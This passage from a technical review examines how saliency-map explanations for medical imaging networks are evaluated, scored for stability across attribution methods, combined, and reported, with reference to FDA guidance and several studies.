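They also write that FDA guidance from 2025 requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk. The document they cite, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is mainly about updating AI devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, explain how they will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews this plan with the original submission, so manufacturers don't need a new submission for each planned change.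 The agency's summary of the guidance doesn't mention explanations. "Requires" is also inaccurate, because FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to a passage quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

A change control plan could still be a good place to name the method. A manufacturer could state that its device uses LayerCAM, describe a possible switch to Grad-CAM++ and specify the tests that the new maps would have to pass.

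A useful filing would have to specify the software and its settings, because the method's name alone would not be enough to reproduce the maps. Lerma and Lucas found programs called Grad-CAM that calculate different things, and the choice of layer also affects the result. If the software and settings had to stay fixed, a manufacturer might keep a poor method to avoid validating a better one. But disclosing them takes little effort, and without disclosure nobody outside the company can check whether a hospital's maps are made the same way as those the regulator saw.

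### Four criteria from FDA researchers

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. They work at the FDA, but the scorecard is a research proposal. It names the attribution method and the software, describes the intended use and known failures, and then reports four criteria in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: do similar inputs get similar explanations?
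2. Plausibility: does the explanation match what experts would mark?
3. Fidelity: does it reflect how the model works? (This is another name for faithfulness.)
4. Usefulness: does it help doctors perform the task better or faster?

Usefulness comes last because it requires a study with medical professionals, while researchers can test the other three on existing data.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared EigenCAM with Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network and measures the effect on its output. When they changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the similarity of the maps, measured by IoU, SSIM and mean squared error, fluctuated noticeably, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions better than EigenCAM's and did better on fidelity.

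The framework leaves pass marks to each application. Elangovan and Ting would like it to cover changes in attribution method as well as in input. Lago and colleagues tested two methods but scored each separately.

Testing a saliency method for plausibility before fidelity could lead evaluators to reject a map that exposes a flaw in the model. For example, a map that highlights a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung is implausible, but it may correctly show what the model relies on. If evaluators tested fidelity first, they would count a faithful but implausible map against the model.

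### Choosing a network for its stability

Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 when explanations are critical, because its IoU was almost the same under both methods. But their rule applies only when networks predict equally well, and DenseNet201 made more than twice as many mistakes as either alternative. The choice would be justified only if its maps helped doctors catch at least the extra errors, and the study didn't test whether the maps help doctors.

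Among equally accurate networks, a preference for stable explanations could favour one that consistently relies on the wrong evidence. *EXAGREE* (2024) instead describes searching the Rashomon set, a group of nearly equally accurate models, for the one whose ranking of the features correlates best with the ranking that stakeholders, such as doctors, would give. This could favour a model that detects a collapsed lung from the collapse itself over one that detects it from the chest tube. The method works only if the explanations are faithful, because otherwise the search could pick a model that merely appears to rely on the features doctors consider important.

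### A penalty for depending on the method

For benchmarks, Elangovan and Ting suggest this score:

score = α · (mean stability across methods) − β · (variance across methods)

With α and β both equal to 1, they report 0.736 for DenseNet201, 0.675 for InceptionV3 and 0.468 for ResNet50V2. They conclude that InceptionV3's variance outweighs its lead under LayerCAM.

Their headline IoUs give a different result. InceptionV3's two scores, 0.777 and 0.643, have a mean of 0.710, and each is 0.067 away from it. The variance is 0.067² ≈ 0.0045, so the combined score is 0.7055. The same calculation for all three networks gives:

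| Network | Mean | Variance | Mean − variance | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.7100 | 0.0045 | 0.7055 | 0.675 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.6945 | 0.00002 | 0.6945 | 0.736 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.4510 | 0.0046 | 0.4464 | 0.468 |

InceptionV3 now comes first. The published scores match IoUs that count every image equally, although the table in the same appendix lists class-weighted IoUs. With equal weighting, DenseNet201 would have come first even without the penalty, because its mean is about 0.054 higher than InceptionV3's and the penalty adds only 0.006 to that lead.

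The penalty is weak because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. Two scores that differ by g have a variance of g²/4, so even a gap of 0.4 between methods would give a network a penalty of only 0.04. With the class-weighted IoUs, β would have to be about 3.4 times α for DenseNet201 to win (0.0155/0.0045). For safety-critical uses, Elangovan and Ting recommend only that β be at least as large as α.

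The ranking also depends on the units. In percentages, InceptionV3 has a mean of 71.0 and a variance of 44.9, so it scores 26.1. DenseNet201 scores 69.45 − 0.20 = 69.25 and ranks well above it.

Using the standard deviation would solve this problem, because it has the same units as the mean. With two methods, the mean minus one standard deviation is the lower of the two scores, which is 0.690 for DenseNet201 and 0.643 for InceptionV3. A benchmark could instead report each network's lowest score, although this score would depend on which methods the benchmark included.

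All these penalties assume that a network should get the same score under every method. But some methods give most networks lower scores, as LIME did in the authenticity study. In the X-ray study, all three networks scored lower under Grad-CAM++, and DenseNet201 was unusual because its score barely fell. Three networks are too few to establish a normal drop, but a large benchmark could subtract each method's average score before calculating the penalty.

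### Combining or aligning explanations

Other researchers try to reduce the disagreement between methods. Elangovan and Ting object that this assumes consensus is always desirable and achievable.

In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) average several methods' feature rankings, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. This favours near-duplicate methods. Suppose methods A and B have an agreement of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with method C. If each method's agreement with itself counts as 1, the average agreement is 0.73 for A and B and 0.53 for C. A and B together then get 73% of the weight, compared with 67% in a plain average, even if only C is right.

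Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations on eight datasets of tables and text. They used each feature's importance as its weight in a simple predictor that looks up the five most similar records. For explanations of individual predictions, their main version did at least as well as a plain average of the rankings on seven datasets, but it beat a predictor with no feature weights on only two and did worse on three. This may be because the published formulas give the most important feature rank 1 and then use the ranks as weights. Unless the code reverses the order, the least important features would have the most influence.

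*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* instead changes the model, using a method called PEAR that adds a training penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, it rose from 56% to 79%. This suggests that the model itself became easier to explain consistently, beyond just satisfying the penalty. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. All the experiments used tabular data, so the effect on saliency maps is unknown.

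*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents PASTA, which predicts how people would rate explanations, based on about 633,000 ratings from 24 people. For one of the six questions, people rated how much an explanation changed after a light disturbance of the image, so PASTA includes a human judgement of stability. This could help identify changes in IoU that nobody would notice. But people may prefer a map that highlights the expected object even if the model relies on something else. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore want researchers to use the PASTA score together with measures of faithfulness.

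Averaging can also hide where the methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data in which explanations agree, and a similar breakdown would be useful for stability scores. For example, InceptionV3's IoU was fairly similar under the two methods for lung opacity but not for COVID-19, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

### A reporting checklist

Templates for reporting explanations already exist. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, describe methods under five headings: function, operation, usability, safety and validation. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report ten more technical items, including which output the method explains, how they scaled and thresholded the map, which random seeds they used and whether the method passed a randomisation test.

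Those lists are for attribution in general. Reporting a score that compares two maps requires further details, which the next table gives, using the chest X-ray study as an example.

| Item | What to report | Chest X-ray study |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The one factor that changed between the maps, and which images the score includes | Training stage (epochs 8 and 19); the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times |
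| Method and layer | Formula, software, treatment of negative gradients, layer and grid size | LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ at the end of the last convolutional block; treatment of negative gradients unclear |
| Threshold and mask area | The rule, and the average share of the image that each mask covers | Value threshold of 0.2; no areas |
| Chance baseline | Expected overlap for masks of that area, and actual overlap between maps of different images | None |
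| Seeds | Number of training runs, and the variation between them | One run per network |
| Class weights | The weights, and the results with equal classes and equal images | Inverse class frequency; the results for each class allow other weightings |
| Second similarity measure | At least one measure that needs no mask, and whether it gives the same ranking | Correlation, among others; no comment on its opposite ranking |
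| Spread over images | Standard deviation, or preferably the full distribution | Standard deviations of 0.128 to 0.174 for IoU |
| Randomised network | Similarity to maps from the same network with random weights | None |

Most of these items take little extra computation. Researchers can calculate mask areas, chance baselines, other weightings and the spread over images from maps they have already made. The randomisation test needs new maps but no training. Only testing several seeds takes much more computation, since five runs of three networks would mean training 15 networks instead of three. Researchers who can't train that many can still limit their claims to the particular copies they trained.
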